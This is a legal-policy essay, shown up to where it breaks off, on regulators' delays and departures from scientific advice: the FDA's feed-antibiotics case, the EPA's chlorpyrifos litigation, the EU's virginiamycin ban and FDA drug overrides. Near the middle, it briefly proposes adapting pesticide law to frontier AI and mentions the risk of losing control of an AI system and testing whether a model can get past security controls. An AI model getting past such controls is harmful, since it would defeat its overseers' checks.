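Farmers put low doses of antibiotics in feed to make animals grow faster on less food. The doses also favour bacteria that can survive the drug, and those bacteria can spread to people. Livestock received four doses of antibiotics for non-medical purposes for every dose that Americans took as medicine, according to Judge Gerard Lynch's majority opinion in the Second Circuit's *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014).

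The FDA began approving these uses in 1951. In 1972 an FDA task force concluded that they promoted resistance, and proposed withdrawing approval unless manufacturers could show that the drugs were safe in feed. The manufacturers' data did not persuade the agency. On 30 August 1977 it published a notice offering the makers of penicillin feed products a hearing on withdrawal, and on 21 October it did the same for tetracyclines, another family of antibiotics. In the notices, the FDA said the manufacturers had "failed to resolve the basic safety questions".

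Congress discouraged the FDA from going further. In 1978 the House committee that controls spending set aside money for a study by the National Academy of Sciences and hinted that the hearings should wait for it. The Academy's 1980 report was largely inconclusive and recommended more research. The following year a Senate committee wrote that it expected the FDA to hold off until that research was complete. Committee reports are not law, but an agency takes a risk when it ignores the people who set its budget. So for some of this period, congressional committees that could have held the FDA to account for its inaction were asking it to wait.

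The FDA stood by its view of the science. When industry groups asked it to withdraw the notices, it refused in 1983 and described the notices as its veterinary director's "formal position that use of the drugs is not shown to be safe". A study it commissioned the next year found that resistant bacteria were likely to pass from food animals to people. In 1997 experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended an end to giving animals low doses of any antibiotic that doctors prescribe for infections, but the FDA still held no hearings.

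Public-interest groups petitioned the FDA on 9 March 1999, about three months after the European Union banned the feed antibiotic virginiamycin, and an overlapping set of groups petitioned again on 7 April 2005. The agency sent only preliminary replies. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and four other organisations sued on 25 May 2011, partly over the delay. The FDA denied both petitions on 7 November, more than 12 years after the first was filed, and withdrew the 1977 notices on 22 December.

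The FDA said that withdrawal proceedings would take many years and a lot of its resources, because it would have to consider the drugs one at a time and update the old notices to reflect current science. It expected to reduce antibiotic use sooner by persuading manufacturers to stop selling the drugs for growth promotion and to put the remaining uses under veterinary supervision. These are sensible reasons, but they do not address the evidence in the petitions, and the FDA did not say that the uses were safe.

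Theodore Katz, a magistrate judge in New York, ruled against the agency twice. The statute requires the FDA to withdraw approval of an animal drug, "after due notice and opportunity for hearing", if it "finds" that new evidence shows the drug "is not shown to be safe". On 22 March 2012 Katz held that the 1977 notices contained such a finding and ordered the FDA to go ahead with the hearings. On 1 June, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Katz (2012) also held that the petition denials were arbitrary. Following *Massachusetts v. EPA*, he reasoned that cost and voluntary programmes had no bearing on the statutory question of whether the drugs were safe.

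The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed both rulings on 24 July 2014 by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the order of events in one badly written sentence of the statute. The petitioners read it to mean that the FDA makes a finding, holds a hearing to test it and then makes a further finding. Judge Lynch, writing for the majority, objected that the sentence mentions only one finding, which most naturally comes at the end of the hearing. On that reading, the FDA must withdraw a drug that fails at a hearing but need not hold one. He added that, because the agency had withdrawn its notices, judges looking for a finding would have to piece together officials' real beliefs from speeches, studies and court filings.

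That also decided the petitions. The statute did not limit what the FDA could consider when deciding whether to start a hearing, so the agency could consider cost and the prospects for cooperation. Lynch declined to judge whether the agency's long inaction was "politically-inspired foot-dragging or wise caution".

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. If Lynch was right, he wrote, the FDA need never begin proceedings against a drug, "no matter how terrifyingly unsafe that drug may be". The same statute forbids the agency to approve a new animal drug that is not shown to be safe, and Katzmann could not believe that Congress had been so much stricter about new drugs than old ones. The FDA had announced its finding and never retracted it, and he did not think it could avoid the consequences by withdrawing the document. He also saw some irony in the complaint that hearings take too long, since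 the agency had proposed them 37 years earlier.

Lynch probably had the better reading of the sentence, but Katzmann was more convincing about the petitions. Lynch distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* on the ground that the Clean Air Act unambiguously compelled action. But the Supreme Court had left the EPA free not to regulate if its reasons related to the question Congress had asked. The Second Circuit could have required the same of the FDA without ordering any hearings. The agency would have had to state, in as little as a paragraph, whether it still considered the drugs not shown to be safe.

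The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* notes that the majority did at least review the refusal, although the FDA had argued that *Heckler v. Chaney* made it unreviewable. That may help future petitioners, but it did not help these ones. Once the court had decided that the FDA had complete discretion, the comment explains, any further analysis of the agency's reasons was superfluous. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Antibiotics in Animal Feed and Thin Statutory Interpretation* (2014), published the day after the ruling, said that the decision "sanctions egregious agency delay".

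Under the voluntary programme, the FDA asked manufacturers in December 2013 to remove growth promotion from their labels within about three years, and by January 2017 they had done so. The FDA's annual reports show that sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals fell by about a third between 2016 and 2017, then stayed roughly level for several years. Sales are an imperfect measure of use, and veterinarians could still authorise low doses to prevent disease, which the petitioners had also wanted to end. Even so, the FDA may well have been right in 2011 that persuasion would work faster than hearings, though that doesn't explain why it took until 2013 to make the request.

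### Chlorpyrifos, 2007 to 2021

Chlorpyrifos kills caterpillars, beetles and other crop pests. It is an organophosphate, one of a group of chemicals that scientists first developed as possible nerve agents during the Second World War. By 2017 it was the most widely used conventional insecticide in the United States.

Food may carry pesticide residue only up to a limit, called a tolerance, which the EPA sets for each crop. Before 1996, the agency weighed a pesticide's safety against its economic benefits. That year Congress unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which largely ended this balancing. The EPA may now "establish or leave in effect" a tolerance only if it determines that the tolerance is safe, meaning that there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all of a person's expected exposures combined, including those from drinking water. The agency must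 also publish a specific determination about infants and children.

In 2006 the EPA found the chlorpyrifos tolerances safe. It relied on the pesticide's best-known effect, blocking an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and treated exposures that blocked no more than ten per cent of the enzyme's activity as harmless. On 12 September 2007 NRDC and another group, Pesticide Action Network North America, petitioned the EPA to revoke all the tolerances. They cited experiments in which mice and rats exposed before birth, at doses thought too low to affect the enzyme, later had trouble thinking and moving. They also cited a Columbia University study of pregnant women and their children, in which children with higher exposure before birth did worse on tests of mental and motor development at age three. Later results linked exposure to lower IQ at seven.

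Rakoff and Bybee (2021), in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan*, wrote opposing opinions about what the EPA did with this petition, though they agreed that it took far too long. The main events before the agency's answer were these:

- **September 2008:** A panel of outside scientists agreed with EPA staff that chlorpyrifos had probably contributed to the children's problems, though other insecticides might have contributed too.
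- **April 2012:** Another panel reached the same conclusion with more confidence. The petitioners asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to order a reply.
- **July 2013:** The court declined because the EPA had promised to finish by February 2014. The agency missed that date.
- **December 2014:** EPA staff published a risk assessment that expressed greater certainty about the harm.
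- **August 2015:** The court called the delay "egregious" and ordered a full response by 31 October.
- **November 2015:** The EPA proposed to revoke every tolerance, because it could not find combined exposure from food and drinking water safe. The court then ordered a final decision by the end of 2016.
- **April 2016:** A third panel agreed that low exposures might cause harm but, with one exception, its members rejected the EPA's method for setting a new limit from chlorpyrifos in umbilical cord blood.
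- **June 2016:** The EPA told the court that it could not meet the deadline and asked for six more months. In August the court allowed three, until 31 March 2017, and said there would be no more.
- **November 2016:** EPA staff published a new assessment that used a different method. They estimated that one- and two-year-olds were getting 140 times the level of concern from food alone.

In March 2017, two months after the Trump administration took office and nine and a half years after the petition was filed, the EPA denied it. The agency said that the science "remains unresolved" and that it would study the question further in its periodic review of the pesticide's registration, which could last until 2022. It also said that it was ruling only because the court had refused to extend the deadline. The court's order had forced the EPA to answer the petition, but the agency still postponed resolving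 the scientific question.

Before going to court, the petitioners had to file objections with the EPA, which left them pending for more than a year. In 2018 a Ninth Circuit panel ordered the agency to revoke the tolerances anyway. A larger group of the court's judges reheard the case and ordered the EPA only to rule on the objections within 90 days. The EPA rejected the objections in July 2019 and added a new reason, that the petitioners' evidence was not valid, complete and reliable enough.

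The court finally ruled on these reasons on 29 April 2021. Jed Rakoff, a New York trial judge sitting with the Ninth Circuit, wrote for a majority of two. The EPA had left the tolerances in effect by denying the petition. The Act allowed this "only if" the agency determined that they were safe, and the EPA admitted that it had made no such determination. Rakoff considered this enough to decide the case. He also found the refusal arbitrary because it contradicted assessments that the agency had never withdrawn. He wrote that more research is always possible, and that the EPA had to decide on the information available. In his view, the agency could determine whether chlorpyrifos harmed children without knowing the mechanism.

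Judge Jay Bybee thought the majority had misread the Act, which requires the EPA to revoke a tolerance that it determines is not safe. The agency had not determined whether the chlorpyrifos tolerances were still safe. In his view, the 2006 safety finding therefore stood unless new evidence was strong enough to overturn it. The scientific panels had expressed real doubts about the studies, and Columbia had not given the EPA its raw data. "Difference is not caprice," he wrote, meaning that an agency does not act arbitrarily just because judges disagree with it.

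Bybee's worry about reopening old findings is reasonable, because anyone can file a petition, but Rakoff did not require a new risk assessment each time. The EPA could turn away a frivolous petition, or consider new evidence alongside the old and reaffirm its earlier finding, but it did neither here. The EPA's changes of position also weaken its excuse that data was missing. It had asked Columbia for the data, dropped the request in 2014, revived it, decided in 2016 that the gap mattered less, and then demanded the data again. The Act requires reasonable certainty that a residue is harmless, and an agency that does not know whether the residue harms children cannot have that certainty, so the uncertainty the EPA cited supported granting the petition.

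### What the two statutes gave the courts to test

The delays in the two cases were similar. The 2005 antibiotics petition waited about six and a half years for its answer, but the earlier one waited longer than the chlorpyrifos petition:

| | Antibiotics in feed | Chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest petition | March 1999 | September 2007 |
| First final answer | November 2011, after 12 years and 8 months | March 2017, after 9 years and 6 months |
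| Action against the product | January 2017, after 17 years and 10 months (voluntary label changes) | August 2021, after 13 years and 11 months (revocation of all tolerances) |

Both statutes contain a safety standard and place the burden of showing safety on those who want to keep the product, but the standard applies at different times. The EPA has to meet it whenever it leaves a tolerance in effect, so a court can ask whether the agency made the required finding and whether its evidence supports one. As the Second Circuit read the animal drug statute, the standard applies only after a hearing, and the FDA decides whether to hold one. If the FDA refuses, a reviewing court has almost no standard for judging its reasons.

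Each agency would probably have got the other's result if it had acted under the other's statute. The FDA's reasons, the cost of hearings and the promise of voluntary measures, would have failed at once under the pesticide law because neither is a finding of safety. The EPA's wish to study the science for a few more years would have been an ordinary exercise of discretion under the animal drug law. The quality of the explanations hardly affected the results. The FDA's explanation was arguably more candid, since the agency did not pretend that its scientists' concerns had faded.

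The judges still disagreed about what the wording required, and each panel split two to one. Katzmann read the FDA's statute as nearly as strict as the EPA's, and Bybee read the EPA's as considerably looser than the majority did. A legislature that wants to bind a regulator would do well to state expressly that the standard applies when the regulator declines to act.

Congress could adapt the pesticide law to frontier AI by letting a company keep offering a model only if an agency determines that it is safe. The agency could then no longer answer an expert warning by saying that it had other priorities. But safety would be harder to determine for AI than for pesticides. Toxicologists can estimate how much chlorpyrifos a toddler eats and compare it with a dose that causes harm. Nobody has a comparable measure for the risk of losing control of an AI system, and the UN's scientific panel declined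 to put a probability on it. An agency required to find "reasonable certainty" of no harm might have to ban every frontier model or sign findings that it could not support. A narrower standard would be easier to apply, such as requiring that a model be unable to get past specified security controls in testing. Courts would have less basis for reviewing the agency's decisions than they do under the pesticide law, but far more than they do under the FDA's discretion over hearings.

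### How the chlorpyrifos ban came undone

The Ninth Circuit gave the EPA 60 days from the date its order took effect to either revoke all the tolerances or modify them and certify that the new ones were safe. The agency could not reopen the fact-finding. On 30 August 2021 it published a rule revoking all the tolerances, effective six months later. Farm groups and a chemical company challenged the rule in the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the Midwest, in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* (2023).

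The dispute was about a proposal the EPA made in December 2020, before it lost in the Ninth Circuit. Agency scientists had found that farmers could probably keep using chlorpyrifos safely on 11 crops in certain states if all other uses on food ended. Cherry growers, for example, could have kept using it only in Michigan. When the EPA wrote the 2021 rule, it believed the Act ruled this option out. The Act required it to add up all "anticipated" exposures, and the EPA counted every existing use because all of them were still legal. The total was too high, so it concluded that no tolerance was safe.

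Judge David Stras, writing for a unanimous panel on 2 November 2023, found this reasoning arbitrary. The EPA was about to end most of the uses it was counting, so it should have anticipated that those exposures would stop. Because it misread its own powers, it never properly considered a partial ban. The highway safety agency lost the carmakers' case, *State Farm*, for a similar reason, having ignored the option of requiring airbags, though that ruling saved a safety rule from repeal rather than striking one down. The EPA's lawyers also argued that the 2020 proposal was only provisional. Stras did not accept this, because the agency had stood by the proposal's scientific findings when it rejected objections to the ban in 2022.

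The two courts put the EPA in a difficult position. One court had forbidden further delay and fact-finding, and the other held that a short deadline did not excuse overlooking an alternative. Bybee had warned that 60 days would virtually guarantee a full revocation. Stras blamed the agency's reading of the law more than its lack of time, but the EPA would probably have explained itself better if it had begun writing its final rule years earlier. Its long delay may therefore be why it lost the ban as well as the earlier case.

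Stras's opinion left the EPA free to impose a full ban again if it considered the alternatives and gave adequate reasons. But the old tolerances came back into force when the court's order took effect on 28 December 2023. A general difficulty with using reasons to check a regulator is that the public remains exposed to the product while the agency reconsiders. The product normally stays on sale if a court rejects the agency's reasons for refusing to act, and it goes back on sale if a court strikes down a ban for poor reasons. A court can prevent this only if the statute is strict enough for it to order action, as the Ninth Circuit did.

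On 10 December 2024 the EPA proposed to revoke every tolerance except those for the 11 crops. Agriculture Dive, a trade news site, reported that those crops had accounted for about 55 per cent of chlorpyrifos use on farms between 2014 and 2018, but that the restrictions could cut the amount applied by 70 per cent because many growers of those crops would also lose access. The site called the proposal somewhat symbolic because manufacturers had already agreed to stop making chlorpyrifos for other crops. Chervenak, who criticised the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Ecology Law Quarterly* in 2025, also writes that farmers may still use the pesticide on 11 food crops. The EPA was due to review the registration again in 2026, 19 years after the petition.

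## Rejecting scientific advice: the European virginiamycin case and its counterparts

In December 1998, when the FDA had still not acted on its 1977 notices on feed antibiotics, the EU's governments banned four antibiotics from animal feed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition (SCAN) had examined one of them, virginiamycin, and found no immediate danger. The American petitioners wanted officials to act on warnings from government scientists, whereas in Europe the politicians were more cautious than their scientists. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, went to court, complaining that they had ignored expert advice.

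### What the committee advised

Farmers had used virginiamycin for more than 30 years to make animals grow faster. Doctors do not prescribe it, but they prescribe other drugs in its family, the streptogramins. French doctors used one, pristinamycin, and a newer one, Synercid, did not yet have EU approval. Hospitals looked likely to need these drugs because two dangerous bacteria were becoming resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment. The fear was that resistance to virginiamycin would spread from farm animals to people and make the related medicines fail. Both sides in the later lawsuit agreed that nobody had proved this for streptogramins.

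Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 under a clause that let a member state suspend an approved feed additive because of new information. Its state veterinary laboratory had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from animals and in bacteria that had infected French hospital patients. The laboratory admitted that there was no serious risk to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, the class of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin. The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion.

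SCAN replied on 10 July, and the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) quotes its conclusions at length. SCAN had seen no new evidence that resistance to streptogramins passes from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. The Danish data included no cases of the vancomycin-resistant gut bacterium that streptogramins might be needed to treat, so Danish doctors would have no use for the drugs for some years. SCAN shared the general worry about resistance genes building up in farm animals, but said nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance moves from livestock to people. It was firmly convinced that no harm would appear while scientists gathered those figures, and thought harm very unlikely for some years afterwards. Monitoring would meanwhile reveal any significant rise in resistance.

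Most of this is science, but SCAN was also in effect advising that Europe could wait. A microbiologist can estimate how soon resistance might spread, but has no special knowledge of how long a society should accept a risk that nobody has measured.

A week later Denmark told the other member states about a new experiment, in which the resistance gene had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. It asked SCAN to look again. In November SCAN replied in one sentence that the study contained no new information on the subject.

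### Why the Council banned it anyway

The Commission proposed a ban, but a committee of national officials could not agree on it, so the decision went to the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. The Council adopted the ban on 17 December as an interim precaution and told the Commission to review it by the end of 2000 in light of new research.

Besides the Danish evidence, the ministers relied on calls from several national bodies, which had by then joined the World Health Organization's experts in urging an end to antibiotics as growth promoters. They also faced a political deadline. When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it won the right to keep its own restrictions on feed antibiotics until the end of 1998, by which time the EU had to decide whether to adopt similar ones. According to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle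 to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), Pfizer told the court that the Council had acted out of political expediency and was chasing an impossible "zero risk".

Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, so it stood to lose a lot from the ban. In June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh protecting public health.

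### The rule in Pfizer

In its judgment of 11 September 2002, the court divided the assessment of a risk between scientists, who estimate how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, and political institutions, which decide how much risk society should accept. In deciding, those institutions may consider how severe the harm would be and whether it could be reversed. They may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive is perfectly harmless. They may act before the proof of a risk is complete, but not on mere conjecture.

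SCAN's advice could not bind the Council. SCAN's members had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, and the court held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". But the court also held that an institution that disregards such an opinion must give specific reasons, compare its own findings with the committee's and explain why it prefers its own. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the most demanding part of the rule, that the science behind those reasons must be "at least commensurate with" the science in the committee's opinion. *Pfizer* therefore requires more than Article 296 TFEU, under which an EU act only has to mention advice that the institution had to obtain.

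The Council argued that the rule did not apply to it because SCAN advised the Commission, not the Council. The court held that the Council still had to address SCAN's advice, because it had not commissioned its own assessment and had adopted a proposal that the Commission based partly on SCAN's work.

### Why the ban survived

The court ruled against Pfizer, finding that the Council had used much of SCAN's analysis but drawn a different conclusion from it. SCAN had said that a full assessment was not yet possible and that resistance genes in animals were a cause for concern. The Council also relied on other scientific work, including three studies on the link between feed antibiotics and resistance in people. Pfizer objected that these studies were inconclusive. The court replied that the Council did not have to wait for a definitive answer, since a precaution would be pointless if officials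 could take it only after the harm had occurred.

The court also accepted the Council's reasons for caring about a risk that SCAN thought remote. SCAN had looked mainly at Denmark, while the Council was legislating for the whole EU. Doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from, even if they seldom use some of them. And resistance, in the court's words, is "virtually irreversible". Irreversibility is the best answer to SCAN's reliance on monitoring, because by the time monitoring detected widespread resistance, it would be too late to undo it. The Council had a weaker answer to SCAN's prediction that no harm would appear for years, but it did not really need to refute that prediction once it had decided that cheaper meat did not justify risking an irreversible loss.

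The court was more lenient about the rat experiment. It held that SCAN's one sentence was not a proper scientific opinion, because SCAN had not followed its own procedures or given reasons. Discussion of the study by national officials could not replace such an opinion, since the officials were not independent and did not publish their analysis. Normally the Council would have needed a proper opinion before relying on the study. The court excused the Council because the institutions already knew enough, from SCAN's first opinion and from the Danish and Pfizer submissions, to understand the study themselves. If later courts applied this exception generously, it could greatly weaken the rule, because officials who have read a lot about a subject will often believe they understand it.

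Scholars disagree about how strict the judgment is. Joseph Corkin thought that EU institutions could easily meet its standard, however inconvenient the advice they received, while Damian Chalmers thought that it placed a very heavy burden on them. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, argues that both are partly right, because the court left the institutions a wide choice of what to do but required extensive reasoning for whatever they chose. Worryingly, he also reports that rejecting scientific advice became so burdensome that the institutions "effectively never did it again" and began to defer to their experts.

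"Never" is too strong, and Paskalev describes a later exception. In *Gowan* (2010), the Commission had restricted a fungicide more tightly than its expert advice supported, and the EU's highest court upheld the restriction after what he considers a perfunctory review of the reasons. He quotes a commentator's complaint that the Commission now had only to give reasons, whether or not they were persuasive. Still, the side effect is plausible. If officials can follow advice without explanation but need a long scientific justification to depart from it, a busy official will usually follow it, even when it is poor. That would be bad for anyone who wants elected officials to take responsibility for decisions about risk.

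*Pfizer* applies equally to an institution that is less cautious than its experts. If SCAN had called virginiamycin dangerous and the Council had renewed its approval, the Council would have had to give the same kind of explanation, and it could not have cited precaution as a justification. But if the Council had left an old approval in place, a court would have had no new act or statement of reasons to examine.

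### The written duty in EU food law

The EU's law on genetically modified food, Regulation 1829/2003, partly avoids this problem because a company's application forces a decision. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the product and publishes an opinion. The Commission then has three months to send a draft decision to a committee of member states. In the draft, the Commission must take account of the opinion, EU law and "other legitimate factors", and it must explain any differences from EFSA's opinion.

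The regulation sets no standard for how good the explanation must be, so the standard has to come from *Pfizer*. EU medicines law is slightly more specific. Its rules on *Placing on the Market* require the Commission to attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences" and send it to the applicant and the member states.

On genetically modified food, the Commission has generally followed EFSA, so it has rarely had to explain a departure from EFSA's advice. Its 2010 approval of the Amflora potato shows what this duty to explain leaves out. EFSA had said that a resistance gene in the potato was very unlikely to reach people, and that in any case the antibiotics it affected were not important in medicine. The World Health Organization then classed those antibiotics as very important. According to Paskalev, EFSA kept its conclusion by treating the first reason as sufficient on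 its own. Because the Commission was following EFSA's advice, it had no departure to explain, even though one of the two original reasons for that advice no longer held. The EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not resubmitted its revised drafts to the member states.

The Commission gave a real explanation for departing from EFSA's advice in a case about health claims on food packaging. Dextro Energy, a German maker of glucose tablets, wanted to advertise that glucose contributes to the body's normal production of energy. EFSA agreed in 2012 that the science supported this, but the Commission refused permission in January 2015. It explained that the claim would encourage people to eat sugar when health authorities, on generally accepted scientific advice, were telling them to eat less. It thought this would confuse consumers even if the label carried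 a warning. The company challenged the refusal and lost in the General Court in 2016 and on appeal in 2017.

This explanation is good in most respects. The Commission accepted EFSA's finding and said openly that it was refusing for a different reason, which anyone could then dispute. The explanation's weak point is its prediction that shoppers would be confused, a factual claim that research could test. The Commission cited no study of how people read such labels. As in *Pfizer*, the officials were more cautious than the scientists.

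### English courts and the nature adviser

English judges have developed a similar duty for public authorities that reject advice from Natural England, the government's statutory adviser on nature. Before an authority approves a project likely to have a significant effect on a protected habitat, it must consult Natural England, and it can normally approve the project only if it is sure that the site will not be damaged. The authority may reject Natural England's advice, but courts require it to give the advice considerable weight and to have "cogent and compelling reasons" for departing from it.

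In *R (Akester) v Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2010), the ferry company Wightlink wanted to run larger ships between Lymington and the Isle of Wight, past protected saltmarsh and mudflats. Wightlink was also a harbour authority, so it had to assess its own plan. Natural England would not rule out harm to the site, but Wightlink preferred the view of its own consultants and began the service. Local people sued, and the High Court declared Wightlink's decision unlawful.

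A council that follows Natural England's advice is in a much safer legal position. In *Shadwell Estates v Breckland District Council* (2013), a landowner challenged a local plan that restricted building near the nests of stone curlews, a rare bird. The landowner had its own expert evidence, but Natural England supported the restriction, and the challenge failed.

The English rule gets much of its force from habitats law. Because the authority must be sure that a project is harmless, a reasonable doubt from Natural England is almost a veto. An authority that wants to be more cautious than its adviser, as the Council did in *Pfizer*, has a much easier task because it only has to show that some real doubt remains.

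### EPA and its clean air advisers

In the United States, Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the Clean Air Act. EPA sets national limits for common air pollutants and must review them at least every five years. It takes advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which has seven independent members. If EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important way from CASAC's recommendations, it must explain why in the proposal, so the public can comment on its reasons before the rule is final.

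The D.C. Circuit's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009) concerned fine particles, which come mostly from burning fuel in engines, power plants and elsewhere. In 2006 EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre of air but kept the annual limit at 15. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) had recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14. The law required a limit that would protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety".

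EPA had based the annual limit entirely on studies of people who breathed polluted air for years. CASAC had also considered studies of short exposures. Three of these, from Phoenix, Santa Clara County in California, and eight Canadian cities, had found harm where the annual average was already below 15. EPA first responded that its approach was consistent with CASAC's advice, which the court rejected because CASAC had directly opposed the limit of 15. EPA also said that it did not dispute the three studies but believed it "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. It stated this preference without ever explaining why the studies had no bearing on the annual limit as well, even though it had used short-term studies for the annual limit in 1997.

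EPA also argued that cutting pollution on the worst days would reduce it on ordinary days too, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But the improvement in those cities had probably come from controls on other pollutants. And a city that already met the daily limit would have to do nothing, even if its air was moderately dirty all year. CASAC had warned EPA about such cities in 2005.

The court excluded late reasons from both sides. Citing *Chenery*, it would not consider an argument that EPA's lawyers first raised in their brief. It also refused to consider a letter that CASAC sent to EPA shortly after the agency's head signed the rule. Advisers who want their objections to count in court therefore have to make them before the agency decides.

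On 24 February 2009 the court sent the annual limit back to EPA for reconsideration, along with separate limits meant to protect visibility. EPA won the rest of the case, which concerned coarser particles. There the court upheld EPA's decision to abolish the annual limit for coarse particles, which CASAC had supported. The court left the fine-particle limits in force so that the public would keep some protection, according to McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA's 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS*. EPA lowered the annual limit to 12 in December 2012, almost four years after the ruling and more than six years after it had rejected CASAC's advice.

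EPA fared better in a later case about ozone, *Mississippi v. EPA*. CASAC had recommended a limit of no more than 0.070 parts per million, and EPA chose 0.075. The D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld that limit and sent back only a secondary standard, which protects things other than health, such as crops. CASAC had not made clear whether it thought the science showed harm at levels above 0.070 or simply wanted a wider margin of safety. EPA would have needed scientific reasons to reject a scientific finding, but it could reject a preference about safety margins because its own preference differed.

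### Three questions for any override

The cases suggest a test that a court, a legislative committee or a journalist could apply whenever an official departs from expert advice:

1. **Did the reasons address the advice actually given?** EPA failed this in 2006 when it claimed to agree with a committee that had asked for a lower limit.
2. **Did they cite evidence of equal quality?** This matters wherever the official disputes a scientific finding. The Council had published studies to set beside SCAN's opinion. In the glucose case the Commission accepted EFSA's science, so it needed evidence only for its own claim about confused shoppers.
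3. **Did they separate scientific disagreement from a choice about acceptable risk?** The Commission did this clearly. The Council did it less clearly, because it was partly disputing how likely resistance was to spread and partly refusing to gamble on it.

The third question is the easiest to abuse. An official who cannot answer the experts on the science can say that the decision was really about acceptable risk, where the experts have no special authority. So one must also check whether the law lets the official decide how much risk to accept. EU law gave the Council wide discretion over this. The Clean Air Act gave EPA much less, because Congress had already required an adequate margin of safety.

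Experts can also mix science with judgments about acceptable risk. SCAN combined its findings with a view about how long Europe could wait, and CASAC's ozone advice lost much of its force because it was unclear which part was science. If the AI Act's scientific panel stated its findings about a model separately from any view about what risk Europe should accept, an official who wanted to do nothing would have to either dispute the findings with evidence that other experts could check, or accept them and say publicly that the risk was worth taking.

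## Drug and vaccine decisions made over experts' objections at the FDA

In the virginiamycin and clean air disputes, officials rejected advice from a separate committee. US drug law also covers disagreements inside the regulator, requiring the FDA to publish its own reviewers' objections when it approves a new drug or vaccine. This has left an unusually full record of overrides, including one on an Alzheimer's drug in 2021 and several on Covid vaccines in 2025.

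### From the review team to the published file

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results, and specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and other disciplines review them. The agency may then take the application to an advisory committee of outside experts, which meets in public and votes on questions the agency has written. The vote does not bind the FDA. A senior official, usually the head of a division or office, makes the decision, and the director of the FDA's drug centre or vaccine centre can overrule that official. The commissioner, whom the president appoints to run the agency, normally takes no part in the decision. Robert Califf, then commissioner, said in 2024 that by tradition career civil servants make 99.95 per cent of decisions about individual products, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID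 shots*.

Congress set out what the FDA must publish after an approval in section 355(l)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*:

- **Within 48 hours:** a summary review with the conclusions of every discipline, any disagreements within the team or with the company, how the agency resolved them, and an explanation of any refusal to concur. The FDA may take longer if it has to redact something.
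- **Within 30 days, if the active ingredient is new:** the whole "action package", which includes the documents the FDA wrote during the review. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary review must add a separate one. For other products, the 30 days begin when the agency receives a third freedom-of-information request.

FDA managers are not allowed to change a scientific review once it is final. This rule protects a dissenting reviewer better than a right to be consulted would, because the public can read the dissent in the reviewer's own words.

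The same section sets looser rules for advisory committees. Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult a committee or summarise in the approval letter why it did not. After a committee makes recommendations, the responsible official has 90 days to review them and tell the "affected persons" the final decision, or why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the reasons for the decision, but does not have to answer the committee's arguments, which the European court did require in *Pfizer*.

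These publication duties also apply only when the FDA approves a drug. If it rejects a drug, or leaves an old one on sale after its own scientists warn that it is dangerous, it has no action package to publish.

Even when the FDA approves a drug, the review file can be late or hard to read. In its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that has sued the agency over its drug reviews, complained of delays in posting these files. According to the group, the FDA used to publish a separate review from each discipline but announced an integrated review process in June 2019. A joint document may make it harder to see who disagreed with whom.

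### The precedent: eteplirsen

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had 12 patients. The FDA used accelerated approval, which is available when a drug for a serious disease changes a surrogate, a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

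Eteplirsen's surrogate endpoint was dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack, and the drug raised it to less than one per cent of the normal level. The advisory committee voted seven to six that this was not enough, and the review team agreed. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, approved the drug anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official who opposed approval, appealed to Califf, then in his first term as commissioner, but Califf deferred to Woodcock. The FDA published the whole dispute, including Unger's report that Woodcock had talked about the manufacturer's need for capital.

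The manufacturer, Sarepta, was years late with the confirmatory trial. In November 2025 it reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two closely related drugs, which the FDA had also approved for raising dystrophin, had missed its main goal. The result casts some doubt on the theory on which Woodcock approved eteplirsen, though it does not settle whether eteplirsen works.

### Aducanumab: the vote and the approval

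Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, Studies 301 and 302, each comparing a high and a low dose with a placebo over 18 months. In March 2019 it stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. A later analysis of all the data found that patients on the high dose in Study 302 declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. But the high dose did not help patients in Study 301.

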